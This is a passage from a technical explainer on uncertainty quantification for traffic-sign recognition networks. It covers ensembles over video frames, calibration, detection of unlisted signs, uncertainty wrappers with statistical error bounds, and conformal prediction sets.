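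The most radical criticism is that two categories are too few. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), by Bickford Smith and colleagues, argues that researchers have used the two terms for several different ideas, including how noisy the data are, how well a model performs and how much its uncertainty would shrink with more data. On this view, mutual information only estimates the uncertainty that more data would remove, and the estimate can be far off. The sign example supports this criticism, because blur counts as irreducible uncertainty even though the next camera frame may remove it within a tenth of a second.

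According to *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026), Bickford Smith and colleagues propose defining uncertainty as the loss expected from the best action, given the model's own beliefs. The reducible part is the amount by which more data is expected to lower that loss. As an invented example, driving at 80 in a 30 zone might carry a loss of 10, and driving at 30 in an 80 zone a loss of 1. If the model is evenly split between the two signs, the best action is to drive at 30, with an expected loss of 0.5. If it is evenly split between two warning signs that call for the same speed, the expected loss is zero. Predictive entropy is 0.693 in both cases. The proposal suits a vehicle well, but somebody has to write down the losses. The beliefs also still come from the same network, so the expected loss would be low for the misread picture too.

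How much a vehicle loses without the split depends on what the uncertainty is used for. If the aim is only to reject readings that are likely to be wrong, predictive entropy or even the ordinary softmax score may be enough. Mucsányi and colleagues found that most methods were about as good as a single ordinary network at telling right answers from wrong ones. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), using the benchmark in the software package *probly*, likewise found a single network highly competitive when a classifier may decline to answer on some ImageNet pictures. Deep ensembles and several other methods clearly did better than the single network on pictures from outside ImageNet's classes, such as close-ups of textures.

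## How well does the uncertainty track errors on real sign images?

Most tests of uncertainty use single photographs, but a car films the same traffic sign many times as it approaches. It can combine those frames into one reading, which changes how much a probabilistic method can still add. *You can have your ensemble and run it too* (Meding, Bodin and colleagues, 2023) measured this on signs from the Zenseact Open Dataset, which the driving-software company Zenseact recorded over two years in 14 European countries. The work grew out of Bodin and Meding's thesis, which includes some tests that are not in the paper.

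### One sign, eleven frames

The dataset has about 446,000 labelled signs in 156 classes, and the team used most of them as single images for training. For the tests, they used an automatic tracker to follow about 30,000 other signs back through the ten preceding video frames, so each test item shows one sign over about two-thirds of a second. People had labelled only the last frame. In the earlier frames the sign is smaller, and sometimes a passing car or a branch covers it, or the tracker drifts off it.

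Every method used ResNet18, a CNN with 18 layers. (A trial with a 50-layer version brought no improvement.) The methods differ in which network reads which frame, and all of them average the softmax outputs over the sequence:

- A single network reads all 11 frames.
- Monte Carlo dropout makes one pass per frame.
- A deep ensemble of five networks reads every frame, which takes 55 passes.
- An ensemble spread over time has the same five networks take turns. The first network reads the first frame, the second reads the second, and the sixth frame goes back to the first network. This takes 11 passes, a fifth of the full ensemble's computation.

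As a baseline, a single network also classified one randomly chosen frame from each sequence. The table gives averages over five runs, all after temperature scaling. The F1 score for a class combines the share of its signs that the network identifies with the share of the network's predictions of that class that are correct. The F1 score here is the average over classes, with rare and common classes weighted equally.

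| Method | Passes | Accuracy | F1 | Accuracy on rare classes | Brier reliability | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, one frame | 1 | 94.85% | 70.4% | 87.4% | 0.0069 | 0.21 |
| Single network | 11 | 97.34% | 81.1% | 87.7% | 0.0124 | 2.88 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 11 | 97.10% | 76.8% | 85.5% | 0.0165 | 4.03 |
| Ensemble spread over time | 11 | 97.60% | 83.3% | 89.5% | 0.0108 | 2.25 |
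| Full ensemble | 55 | 97.64% | 82.7% | 89.4% | 0.0108 | 2.25 |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from the extra frames. Per 10,000 signs, the single network made about 515 errors with one frame and 266 with eleven. Alternating between five networks reduced the errors to 240, and running all five on every frame removed only four more. The difference between 266 and 240 is small but much larger than the variation between runs.

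Comparing against one random frame makes averaging look somewhat better than it is, since a random frame is often a distant one. In the thesis, the last frame alone was more accurate than the average over the whole sequence. A plain average gives a blurred, distant sign the same weight as a sharp, close one, so a system that gave more weight to larger crops might do better than any result in the table.

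The rare classes are those with at most 500 training examples, and the test set has 625 sequences of them. The single network misread about 77 of these sequences and the spread-out ensemble about 65. Extra frames hardly helped, as the single network's accuracy rose by only 0.3 points between one frame and eleven. That makes sense if the errors come from gaps in what the network has learned about a class, because the same gaps would affect every frame. Five separately trained networks have somewhat different gaps. Still, the ensemble's advantage is only about a dozen signs, and results varied much more from run to run for the rare classes than for the whole test set.

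Monte Carlo dropout came last among the methods that read the full sequence. This is weak evidence against it, because the team did not tune the dropout rate (0.2 after every non-linear step in the network) and ran only one pass per frame instead of the usual many.

The saving in computation is counted in passes, and nobody measured the time saved in a car. All five networks still need storage, and Meding and colleagues expect that at least two would have to be in working memory at once.

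### Why did calibration get worse over a sequence?

Reading more frames made the single network more accurate and less calibrated. Its ECE rose from 0.21 to 2.88 percentage points. Brier reliability, the other calibration measure in the table, nearly doubled. It is one of three parts into which the Brier score splits:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

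Reliability is the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, so lower is better. Resolution measures how much the observed frequencies differ between groups of predictions. The last term depends only on the mix of classes. Unlike ECE, Brier reliability covers the probabilities of all classes.

The likely cause is that temperature scaling and averaging both lower confidence. The team chose the temperature on single frames, where it corrected the networks' overconfidence, but averaging several predictions lowers confidence further. Suppose a network assigns the right class a probability of 0.99 in the eight nearest frames of a sequence and 0.30 in the three most distant ones. The average is 0.80. Each value may be well calibrated for its own frame, but if 97% of the signs with this pattern are classified correctly, the combined confidence is 17 points too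 low.

Meding and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation, but their figures support it. The highest value in an average of several predictions can't exceed the average of their highest values, so confidence over a sequence is at most the mean confidence over its frames. On single frames, accuracy was 94.85% and ECE was 0.21, so mean confidence was at most about 95.1%. Accuracy over sequences was 97.34%. The single network was therefore underconfident on sequences by at least 2.3 points on average, which accounts for most of its ECE of 2.88.

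Without temperature scaling, the network's usual overconfidence partly offsets the effect of averaging. Scaling removes the overconfidence but not the effect of averaging. Bodin and Meding indeed found that scaling made the single network's calibration on sequences clearly worse by both measures, although it had lowered ECE on single frames. For the ensembles, scaling improved Brier reliability on sequences but raised ECE.

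This weakens the ensembles' apparent clear lead in the table. The 2.88 is for a single network with temperature scaling, and the same network did better on sequences without it. Part of the ensembles' lead may also come from their lower temperature. An ensemble is less overconfident before scaling, so it needs a lower temperature, and its members lose less confidence before the averaging over frames. The thesis draws no conclusion about which method is best calibrated on familiar signs, which seems right.

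The same effect appears inside an ensemble on a single picture. When Bodin and Meding gave each of five networks its own best temperature and then averaged their outputs, the ECE on validation pictures was 0.82 points. When they used one temperature for the averaged output, it was 0.28 points. The best temperature rose steadily over the 30 epochs (passes through the training set), so the networks grew more overconfident as they learned. Early in training, the ensembles were underconfident.

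A remedy would be to fit the correction on whole sequences, after the averaging. Meding and colleagues suggest a calibration step of this kind, but it needs labelled sequences, which are harder to produce than labelled single pictures. Until then, the system tends to be underconfident, which is less harmful than overconfidence because it leads the system to doubt readings it could have used.

### Darker, greyer and noisier pictures

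A system ought to be unsure in some cases, such as when a sign is very dark. Bodin and Meding tested this by altering the test sequences step by step. They lowered the brightness, contrast and colour saturation separately from 100% to 0, five points at a time, and also rotated, sheared, blurred and recoloured the signs and added random noise. At each step they measured accuracy, Brier reliability and mean entropy.

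All the methods lost accuracy at about the same rate, so using a probabilistic method did not make sign recognition more robust. Entropy rose as accuracy fell, as it should, but calibration also got worse, so the predicted confidence did not fall enough to match the increase in errors.

Darkening shows the problem most clearly. At a brightness of zero every crop is black, so an ordinary network must give the same class with the same confidence for every sign. The probability should be spread widely over the classes, but every method except Monte Carlo dropout gave overconfident predictions on pictures with almost no brightness or contrast. Dropout had the highest entropy at a given level of alteration and apparently stayed calibrated as the pictures darkened. However, it had been less accurate and less calibrated on unaltered signs, and a method that gives higher uncertainty on every picture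 will do well on black ones.

Removing the colour did much less harm. Accuracy stayed at roughly 90% or more even for grey pictures, presumably because shape and digits identify most signs. Shifting the hue, which gives a sign the wrong colours, reduced accuracy far more. Dropout kept its calibration less well than many of the other methods on desaturated pictures, although it had an advantage on dark ones.

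Single networks without temperature scaling had the most trouble with rotation, hue, motion blur and noise. Scaling closed most of the gap to the ensembles, except on noisy images, where the single networks were still poorly calibrated. An ensemble might therefore help more in a car with a poor sensor than it did in these tests overall. It is less certain how well the darkening test applies to night driving, because lowering pixel values does not reproduce headlight glare or the extra camera noise in low light.

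### Signs outside the list

Annotators of the Zenseact dataset labeled any sign outside the regular classes "NotListed", such as destination signs, parking signs and rare special signs. None of the networks trained on these signs, so they serve as a test of unfamiliar input. Accuracy can't be scored because the right answer is not among the networks' classes. Bodin and Meding measured entropy in bits instead, so an even split between eight classes gives 3.

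The entropy was close to zero on most familiar signs. On NotListed signs, a single network averaged 1.19 bits for one frame and 2.10 bits for a sequence of eleven frames. A full ensemble of five networks averaged 2.04 bits for one frame, so using eleven frames raised the entropy about as much as using five networks. Going from five networks to ten added only 0.16 bits on single frames.

A higher average is useful only if it separates the unfamiliar signs from the familiar ones. To test this, the team chose an entropy threshold for each method using half of the sequences, then used it to flag signs as unlisted in the other half.

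| Method, on sequences | Mean entropy on NotListed signs | Threshold | NotListed signs flagged | Familiar signs flagged | All decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 2.10 | 0.71 | 90.5% | 11% | 89.5% |
| Single network, scaled | 2.94 | 1.46 | 90.6% | 8% | 91.6% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.00 | 1.43 | 90.0% | 8% | 91.0% |
| Ensemble spread over time | 2.53 | 1.05 | 92.2% | 8% | 91.9% |
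| Full ensemble | 2.66 | 1.07 | 91.9% | 8% | 91.9% |

The share of familiar signs flagged and the share of NotListed signs in the test are both calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy. About a third of the test sequences were NotListed signs, so a program that called every sign familiar would have been right about 66% of the time.

Temperature scaling takes very little computation, and it brought the single network within 0.3 points of the ensembles. For this task, a plain softmax output, averaged over frames and scaled, does almost as well as a probabilistic method. Scaling the ensembles hardly changed their results. Dropout had the highest entropy on unlisted signs but did not detect them better, because its entropy was also higher on familiar ones.

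The thresholds differ by a factor of two between methods, so an engineer can't reuse one network's threshold for another. Choosing them also required examples of unlisted signs. The value of an alarm depends on how common unlisted signs are. If a system knew more classes and only one sign in 20 fell outside its list, the full ensemble would flag about 46 of the 50 unlisted signs in every 1,000, along with 77 familiar ones. Most alarms would then be false, although many of the false ones would be for covered or slanted signs that deserve some doubt anyway.

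A number of NotListed signs still had an entropy near zero. Bodin and Meding examined them and found that some were mislabelled. These belonged to a listed class and the network had recognised them, so its confidence was justified. Others closely resembled a listed class. Signs for weight, height and length limits are round, with black numbers on white inside a red border, like the speed limit signs of many countries. Arrows on parking and lane signs resemble those on mandatory turn signs.

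The mislabelled signs make the detection results look worse than they are, and the near-familiar signs are the most important failures. If the network confidently reads a weight limit as a speed limit, the car could act on the wrong number. A large blue destination sign is easy to flag, and missing it is probably harmless because it doesn't resemble any sign the car must obey. The thesis shows examples of both groups but does not count them, so the roughly 8% of unlisted signs that the ensembles failed to flag could be mostly labelling errors or mostly dangerous confusions.

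### How many good readings must a car refuse?

A system can use uncertainty to flag unfamiliar signs and, more generally, to reject any reading that is likely to be wrong. In *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, Weiss and Tonella (2021) call the component that rejects these readings a supervisor. It compares the uncertainty of each prediction with a threshold. If the uncertainty is above the threshold, the system ignores the prediction and does something safe instead.

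They tested supervisors on four collections of images, one of which combines traffic signs from several European sources. Many of its pictures are of poor quality, and its classes vary widely in size. The classifier correctly classified only 81% of the ordinary test pictures, far below the 97% that Meding and colleagues reached on sequences two years later. Its error counts are therefore outdated, but the trade-off they illustrate still applies.

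Weiss and Tonella used validation images to set each threshold so that it would reject a chosen share of correct predictions, such as 1% or 10%. They then applied it to ordinary test images and to images with added corruptions. Their rounded results for the highest softmax score, the simplest measure they tried, give roughly the following figures per 1,000 signs.

| Test pictures | Target share of correct readings refused | Errors caught | Errors accepted | Correct readings refused |
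|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1% | 101 of 190 | 89 | 9 of 810 |
| Ordinary | 10% | 167 of 190 | 23 | 82 of 810 |
| Corrupted | 1% | 125 of 210 | 85 | 25 of 790 |
| Corrupted | 10% | 189 of 210 | 21 | 111 of 790 |

The supervisor can catch the first half of the errors while refusing few correct readings. At the 1% setting, it stopped about 11 errors for every correct reading it refused. At the 10% setting, it caught 66 more errors but refused 73 more correct readings. On corrupted pictures, it let through about as many errors as before, but only by making more refusals than the target allowed. That is a reasonable way to fail, though these corruptions were fairly mild and lowered the classifier's accuracy by only two points.

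Weiss and Tonella compared 11 combinations of a network type and an uncertainty measure. On traffic signs, the plain softmax score came first, with an average rank of 2.4. The four measures based on Monte Carlo dropout had average ranks between 5.5 and 6.6. The best measure for ensembles was the share of members that disagree with the overall answer, with an average rank of 4.5. Predictive entropy and mutual information for ensembles both averaged 10.25. On small photographs of objects, the order was almost reversed, and an ensemble with predictive entropy ranked 1.3 while the softmax score ranked 9.7.

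The score behind plain softmax's striking result is a poor guide here. It is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on accepted predictions and the share of predictions accepted. With a classifier that is right 81% of the time, a supervisor that accepts everything has an accuracy of 0.81 and an acceptance rate of 1, which gives a score of 0.895. A perfect supervisor, which refuses every error and nothing else, has an accuracy of 1 and an acceptance rate of 0.81, so its score is the same. The softmax supervisor at the 1% setting also scores 0.895, although it let 89 of 190 errors through. Refusing an error counts against a supervisor because it lowers the acceptance rate. A designer who cares more about accepted errors than about refusals could prefer a method that ranked lower.

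The methods performed similarly in the experiment. At the 10% setting, accuracy on the accepted signs was between 97% and 98% for all 11 combinations. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, later reran all the experiments and added Bayesian neural networks, so the 2021 ranks are a first measurement.

Two rates from *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics* (Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues, 2020) can be used to compare supervisors without the problem with the score. The remaining error rate is the share of all pictures that the system accepts and gets wrong, and the remaining accuracy rate is the share that it accepts and gets right. Refusing an error lowers the remaining error rate and doesn't change the remaining accuracy rate, as it should. The softmax supervisor of Weiss and Tonella had a remaining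 error rate of 8.9% and a remaining accuracy rate of 80% at the 1% setting, and 2.3% and 73% at the 10% setting.

Henne and colleagues plotted the two rates against each other for every threshold on three datasets, including GTSRB. Ensembles of seven networks gave the best trade-off on all three, ahead of plain softmax and Monte Carlo dropout with 100 passes, but they require seven times the computation of a single network. This comparison is probably the better evidence on ranking, since it does not depend on one threshold or on a particular way of combining the two rates.

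They also found promise in a cheaper method, learned confidence, in which the network has a second output $c$ between 0 and 1. During training, the program replaces the predicted probabilities $p$ with a mixture of the prediction and the correct label $y$:

$$p' = c\,p + (1 - c)\,y$$

A low $c$ gives the network part of the answer but adds a penalty that grows as $c$ falls. Suppose the penalty is $-\ln c$. If the network gives the right class a probability of only 0.1, setting $c$ to 0.5 reduces the total loss from 2.30 to 1.29. If it gives the right class 0.95, the same $c$ raises the loss from 0.05 to 0.72. Training thus pushes $c$ down only on pictures that the network tends to get wrong. In use, a single pass yields both the class and the confidence. The method worked considerably better with the 16-layer VGG16 than with the six-layer CNN that the team used for the other methods.

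They left evidential deep learning, which replaces softmax with an estimate of the evidence for each class, out of the GTSRB comparison because it did not work reasonably well with either network. Monte Carlo dropout also failed on VGG16, giving almost the same output on every pass for all three datasets. They suspect that such a large network learns many redundant routes to the same answer, so switching off some units barely changes the output. If so, agreement between the passes reflects the network's spare capacity and gives little information about whether the reading is right.

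Choosing a threshold is harder when the classifier is more accurate. Suppose a classifier read 97.3% of signs correctly, making 27 errors per 1,000 signs, and a supervisor caught the same shares of errors as the softmax score did on ordinary pictures in 2021. The 1% setting would catch about 14 of the errors and refuse 10 correct readings. The 10% setting would catch 24 and refuse 97, so catching ten more errors would mean refusing nearly 90 more correct readings.

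## Can a confidence value carry a statistical guarantee?

An engineer can use a confidence threshold to balance errors against refused readings, but the threshold doesn't guarantee a limit on how often the accepted readings will be wrong. A probabilistic CNN doesn't guarantee one either, because its confidence depends on the prior, the approximation to the posterior and the design of the network, and is calculated without counting errors on new pictures. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, note that the predictions of Bayesian neural networks and deep ensembles have no statistical guarantees. Temperature scaling fits the confidence to held-out pictures but doesn't account for chance in which pictures were held out.

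A statistical guarantee is an upper limit on the error rate, such as "at most 0.3% of readings in these conditions are wrong", calculated by a procedure that seldom sets the limit too low. The calculation relies on counting errors, so it works for any classifier, including an ordinary CNN. Uncertainty wrappers give an upper limit on the error rate of a single answer, while conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers.

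### Three sources of error

Kläs and Sembach (2019), in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, introduced the uncertainty wrapper with traffic sign recognition as their example. It is a separate model that treats the classifier as a closed box and estimates how likely each reading is to be wrong. It distinguishes errors by their source:

- Model fit covers the errors that remain under good conditions, for example because the network had too few training pictures.
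- Input quality covers the additional errors caused by rain, backlight, a dirty lens and the like.
- Scope compliance covers use outside the intended conditions, such as a classifier for German signs in another country.

A car can measure rain and location directly, but data uncertainty and model uncertainty have to be inferred from the network's outputs, and the two estimates tend to overlap.

Bandyszak, Jöckel and colleagues (2021), in *Handling Uncertainty in Collaborative Embedded Systems Engineering*, describe the wrapper's steps for a vehicle that needs the speed limit to join a platoon. First, the wrapper turns signals such as the rain sensor's into quality factors. A decision tree, which is a sequence of yes-or-no questions about these factors, then assigns the picture to a group with a known limit on its error rate, $u_q$. Meanwhile, another part of the wrapper uses the GPS position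 to estimate the probability $p_{out}$ that the car is outside the intended scope. The combined limit is

$$u = u_q\,(1 - p_{out}) + p_{out}$$

With $u_q$ at 0.3% and $p_{out}$ at 0.05%, this gives 0.35%. The last term counts every reading outside the scope as wrong. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* makes this worst-case assumption because representative samples are not available for all such cases.

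A poster by Kläs and Jöckel, *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, illustrates the result for a reading of "speed limit 50". The wrapper gives an upper bound on the error probability at a requested confidence level of, for example, 99.99%, which means that the bound should very seldom be too low. The bound is 0.2% on a dry day in Germany, 1.7% in rain of 7 mm an hour, and 100% in New York.

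### No errors in 1,000 pictures

A program builds the tree from pictures with known quality factors and a record of whether the classifier read each one correctly. It tries many questions, such as whether the rain exceeds 3 mm an hour, and keeps the one that best separates errors from correct readings. That question splits the pictures into two groups, and the program then splits each group in the same way.

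The error rates in the finished groups are misleadingly low because the program chose its questions to suit the pictures in those groups. An engineer therefore sorts a new set of pictures, called the calibration set, into the same groups and counts the errors again.

Suppose one group contains 1,000 calibration pictures and the classifier reads all of them correctly. The observed error rate is zero, but a classifier with a true error rate of 0.1% would also get through 1,000 pictures without an error about 37% of the time. If the true rate is $p$ and the pictures are independent, the chance of no errors is $(1-p)^{1000}$. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

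$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003$$

So the group's limit is 0.3%. If there are errors, the same reasoning uses the chance of seeing that many or fewer.

| Errors in 1,000 pictures | Observed rate | 95% upper bound | 99.9% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30% | 0.69% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.47% | 0.92% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.7% | 2.4% |

The 95% means that if many engineers each repeated the procedure with their own 1,000 pictures, at most 5% of them would get a bound below the true rate. A tree with 20 groups could therefore average one bound that is too low, which is a reason to choose a stricter confidence level.

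Finer groups fit the conditions more closely, but they contain fewer pictures. At 99.9% confidence, a group of 200 pictures can't have a bound below 3.4%, even if the classifier reads them all correctly. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) applied the method to blood cell classification and tested a version that used the predicted cell type as one of the factors. Adding the predicted class would be useful for the rarer signs, since the same rain may affect some classes more than others. But the study accepted groups of only 50 cells for some types, and at its 99% confidence level, the lowest possible bound for a group that size is 8.8%.

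The bound is also an average over its group. If a group contains 990 clean signs and 10 covered in graffiti, and no factor measures graffiti, all 1,000 signs receive the same bound.

### Do the test pictures represent the road?

The calculation is simple, but the conditions for applying it are demanding. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) lists three: the test pictures must be new to the classifier, they must represent the intended conditions, and their labels must be correct. In the paper's example, the test must show with 99.99% confidence that a car misses at most 0.2% of stop signs without a warning. With 100,000 pictures of stop signs, the classifier has to miss fewer than 149. This limit is below 200, which is 0.2% of the pictures, to allow for luck in the test.

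They then add other factors one at a time. Including use outside the scope makes the test harder to pass, while including warnings makes it easier because a miss with a warning isn't counted as dangerous.

| Included in the calculation | Bound the test must meet | With 0.1% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Test result only | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Also 0.05% use outside the scope | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Also warnings for at least 30% of misses | 0.21% | 0.11% |
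| Also a GPS check for leaving Germany | 0.25% | 0.15% |

In the first row, the classifier must have fewer than 64 misses, rather than fewer than 149, once wrong labels are taken into account. Kläs and colleagues assume the worst case, in which every wrong label hides a real miss. This is harsh but has some basis, because pictures that people mislabel are often hard for the classifier too. On this assumption, a test set with 0.2% wrong labels could never demonstrate a miss rate of 0.2%, however many pictures it had.

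The bound assumes independent trials, but at 30 pictures per sign, 1,000 GTSRB pictures show only about 33 signs. If a classifier tends to read all the pictures of one sign correctly or all of them wrongly, the evidence is closer to 33 trials than to 1,000. With no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 8.7% for 33 trials and 0.3% for 1,000. The true strength of the evidence lies somewhere between the two.

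GTSRB also has no weather records or night pictures, so it can't represent a year of driving as it stands. In *Increasing Trust in Data-Driven Model Validation*, Jöckel and Kläs (2019) built a program that adds quality defects to GTSRB pictures at three levels: the sign, its surroundings and the sensor. The program uses conditional probabilities so that the defects occur in realistic combinations.

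Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, used a version of this program with nine defects: rain, darkness, haze, natural backlight, artificial backlight, dirt on the sign, dirt on the lens, a steamed-up lens and motion blur. They combined historical records from the German weather service with street locations from OpenStreetMap to create 2.7 million settings. For calibration and testing they drew settings at random, so common weather appeared more often than rare weather. The pictures used to train the tree instead had each defect at low, medium and high intensity.

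This makes the mix of conditions much more realistic, but it adds no new signs, and the artificial rain and darkness may affect a classifier differently from the real thing. The amount of artificial rain is also known exactly, while a car has to rely on a rain sensor or on another network that estimates rain from the picture. Groß and colleagues believe their results would hold for natural pictures because the defects are so realistic, but they didn't test this.

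### Ten frames and one bound

The networks of Meding and colleagues became underconfident when their predictions were averaged over a sequence, so fitting a correction after the averaging seemed the natural remedy. Groß and colleagues did this with a wrapper. They had 1,307 series of pictures from the GTSRB training set, each showing one sign as the car approached, and used 522 for training, 392 for calibration and 392 for testing. They applied 28 weather settings to each calibration and test series, then took ten consecutive frames from each resulting series, starting at a random point.

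A CNN read every frame separately, and the sign with the most votes so far became the fused reading. The most recent frame decided ties, so voting could only change the result from the third frame onwards. Averaged over all ten positions, the error rate was 7.89% for single frames and 5.57% for fused readings. By the tenth frame, the fused error rate was down to 3.69%. These rates are well above those on the original GTSRB pictures because the added defects made the signs harder to read.

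Combining the uncertainties from a series of frames is harder than combining the answers. Multiplying the frames' chances of error gives the chance that all of them are wrong only if the errors are independent, and Groß and colleagues found strong dependence within a series. For example, a dirty lens affects every frame, and the network may make the same mistake in each. If each of ten frames has a 10% chance of error, the product is one in ten billion, but the actual chance that all ten are wrong could be much higher.

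Their solution was a second decision tree, calibrated on fused readings. Besides the ordinary quality factors, it uses four facts about the sequence: the share of frames that agree with the fused reading, the number of frames so far, the number of different answers, and the total certainty of the agreeing frames. They compared this tree with simpler rules.

| Error estimate for the fused reading | Brier score | Overconfidence |
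|---|---|---|
| Wrapper on the current frame only | 0.0498 | 0.00004 |
| Product of all the frames' estimates | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Highest of the frames' estimates | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Lowest of the frames' estimates | 0.0481 | 0.0002 |
| Wrapper with sequence factors | 0.0356 | 0.0 |

The Brier score here covers only whether the reading is right or wrong, so it isn't comparable with scores over all the classes. Overconfidence is the part of the score that comes from uncertainty estimates below the observed error rate. The product has a slightly better Brier score than the wrapper on the current frame, but its overconfidence is more than 100 times the wrapper's, which makes it a poor choice for a safety function.

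A program that assigned every fused reading the average error rate of 5.57% would score 0.0526. The wrapper on the current frame improves on this by only 5%, and the wrapper with sequence factors by 32%. Weather and lighting therefore helped fairly little to identify wrong readings, at least as this tree used them, and agreement between frames helped much more. Two of the four sequence factors, the share of agreeing frames and their total certainty, were enough to reach the best score.

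With this wrapper, 65.9% of readings received the lowest bound on error probability, which was 0.72% at a confidence level of 99.9%. That was nearly twice as many readings as with the single-frame wrapper, whose lowest bound was more than twice as high.

The 0.72% bound, however, treats pictures of the same sign in 28 kinds of weather as separate evidence, and the calibration set contained only 392 physical signs. If each sign counted as one trial, 392 trials without an error would support a bound of only 1.7% at the same confidence level. The measured overconfidence was zero on the 392 test signs, which is reassuring, but those signs came from the same recordings.

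### Jumps between groups

A decision tree has sharp boundaries. In an example by Gerber and colleagues, a factor rises from 4.49 to 4.52, and the estimated error probability jumps from 0.1 to 0.6 because the case has crossed into another group. Both numbers may be correct averages for their groups. But a vehicle that slows down when uncertainty exceeds a threshold could brake because a sign was 15.1 metres away instead of 14.9, and release the brake a moment later.

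Gerber and colleagues tested five smoother alternatives on pedestrian detection in a driving simulator, using about 400,000 cases for calibration and another 400,000 for evaluation. One of them, a random forest, averages the estimates of many trees. Fuzzy and soft trees send a case down several branches at once, with weights that change gradually near a boundary. The researchers tested both types as single trees and as averages over several trees.

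All five alternatives reduced the jumps, but only the random forest had a better Brier score than the single tree, 0.119 compared with 0.122. Its Brier reliability, where lower is better, was 0.113, compared with 0.0007 for the tree, and about half of that 0.113 came from overconfidence. The other alternatives were even less reliable. This is probably because a single tree's estimate comes from counting the errors in one group of calibration cases, whereas a blend of several groups does not match any group whose errors were counted.

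For a safety function, the plain tree therefore seems the better choice despite its jumps. The vehicle can smooth its response, for example by waiting until the bound has been low for several frames before it speeds up. The result may not hold exactly for traffic signs, since the study used simulated pedestrians and a different network.

### A set of signs instead of one

For an unclear picture, conformal prediction can return a set of signs, such as {30, 80}, instead of naming one sign and limiting its error probability. These sets contain the true sign at a chosen average rate. The method works with any model that can rank its possible answers. *Uncertainty* (2025), an introductory text, covers it alongside other ways of quantifying uncertainty in neural networks and simpler models.

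The common version begins with $n$ held-out pictures. For each picture, the program computes a score of 1 minus the softmax probability of the true class, so a high score means that the network gave the right answer little support. It sorts the scores and takes the one at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, as the cut-off $q$. Here $\alpha$ is the share of misses that the engineer will accept. For a new picture, the set contains every class $c$ whose probability is high enough:

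$$C(x) = \{\,c : p_c(x) \ge 1 - q\,\}$$

With 999 held-out pictures and $\alpha$ = 5%, the cut-off is the 950th smallest score. If that score is 0.92, a class needs a probability of at least 8% to be included in the set. A blurred sign with 55% for "30", 35% for "80" and 6% for "50" gets the set {30, 80}. A sharp sign with 98% for "30" gets {30}.

The guarantee follows from ranking the scores. If the new picture comes from the same source as the 999 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950, in which case the set contains the true sign. The guarantee holds even if the softmax probabilities aren't calibrated. A poor network still meets the target, but its sets are larger and less useful.

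A car that always obeys the lowest limit in such a set will exceed the true limit on at most 5% of speed limit signs, provided the cut-off was chosen using speed limit signs. That is still far too many for a road vehicle. A miss rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 held-out pictures. With exactly 999, the cut-off is the worst score among them, so a single mislabelled picture could fill every set with dozens of signs.

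The guarantee also applies only on average. Suppose 80% of pictures are bright and 20% are dark. Sets that contain the true sign for 99% of the bright pictures and 79% of the dark ones meet the 95% target overall, but they miss the true sign in dark pictures about four times as often as the target allows. *JUCAL* similarly notes that calibration can prevent a model from being overconfident on average, but that adapting the uncertainty to each input is harder.

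*Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods and a combination of them. The wrapper gave the most reliable error estimates for single answers, a task conformal prediction wasn't designed for. For sets, the combination adapted best to individual inputs and came closest to the target rate under different conditions. This makes sense because a wrapper's tree already separates bright pictures from dark ones, and a program can choose a separate cut-off for each group if every group has enough held-out pictures.

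### When the road changes

Both guarantees assume that the pictures seen in use come from the same source as the held-out ones. If winter raised the share of dark pictures from 20% to 60%, without changing the dark pictures themselves, the conformal sets in the example would contain the true sign only 87% of the time. A wrapper with darkness among its factors would handle this shift better, because each group has its own bound and more pictures would fall into the group with the higher one.

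Neither method accounts for changes within a group. Snow, for example, was not among the nine added defects. If no factor measures it, a sign half-covered in snow on a bright, dry day could fall into the best group and receive a bound calculated from clear signs. A sign of an unknown class is an even bigger problem for conformal prediction. Its true class isn't on the network's list, so no prediction set can contain it, and the set for a weight-limit sign might contain only the speed limit of 30.

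More calibration pictures from the old conditions would tighten the bound only for those conditions. An engineer could collect labelled pictures from the new conditions and repeat the calibration, but the car needs some way to detect the change before then.

Kläs and colleagues account for such changes through the probability of use outside the scope, which they let grow over time as sign designs and surroundings change. They estimate it from fleet data and expert judgement, so the final guarantee depends partly on opinion. A GPS check can reduce this probability by an amount engineers can estimate. Other checks compare new pictures statistically with the training data, as Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* (2024) demonstrates with house numbers instead of signs. Kläs and colleagues recommend these checks as a last line of defence but leave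 them out of the calculation, because estimating how much such a check would catch requires a representative sample of everything outside the scope, which nobody has.

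## Why can a probabilistic CNN be confident about an unfamiliar image?

Statistical bounds hold only for pictures like the held-out ones, so a car needs another way to recognise pictures that differ from them. A probabilistic CNN seems to provide one, because the networks sampled from its posterior should agree on familiar signs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. This disagreement would raise the mutual information. Similarly, in Gal and Ghahramani's carbon dioxide experiment, predictions from different passes varied more for inputs far from the training data.

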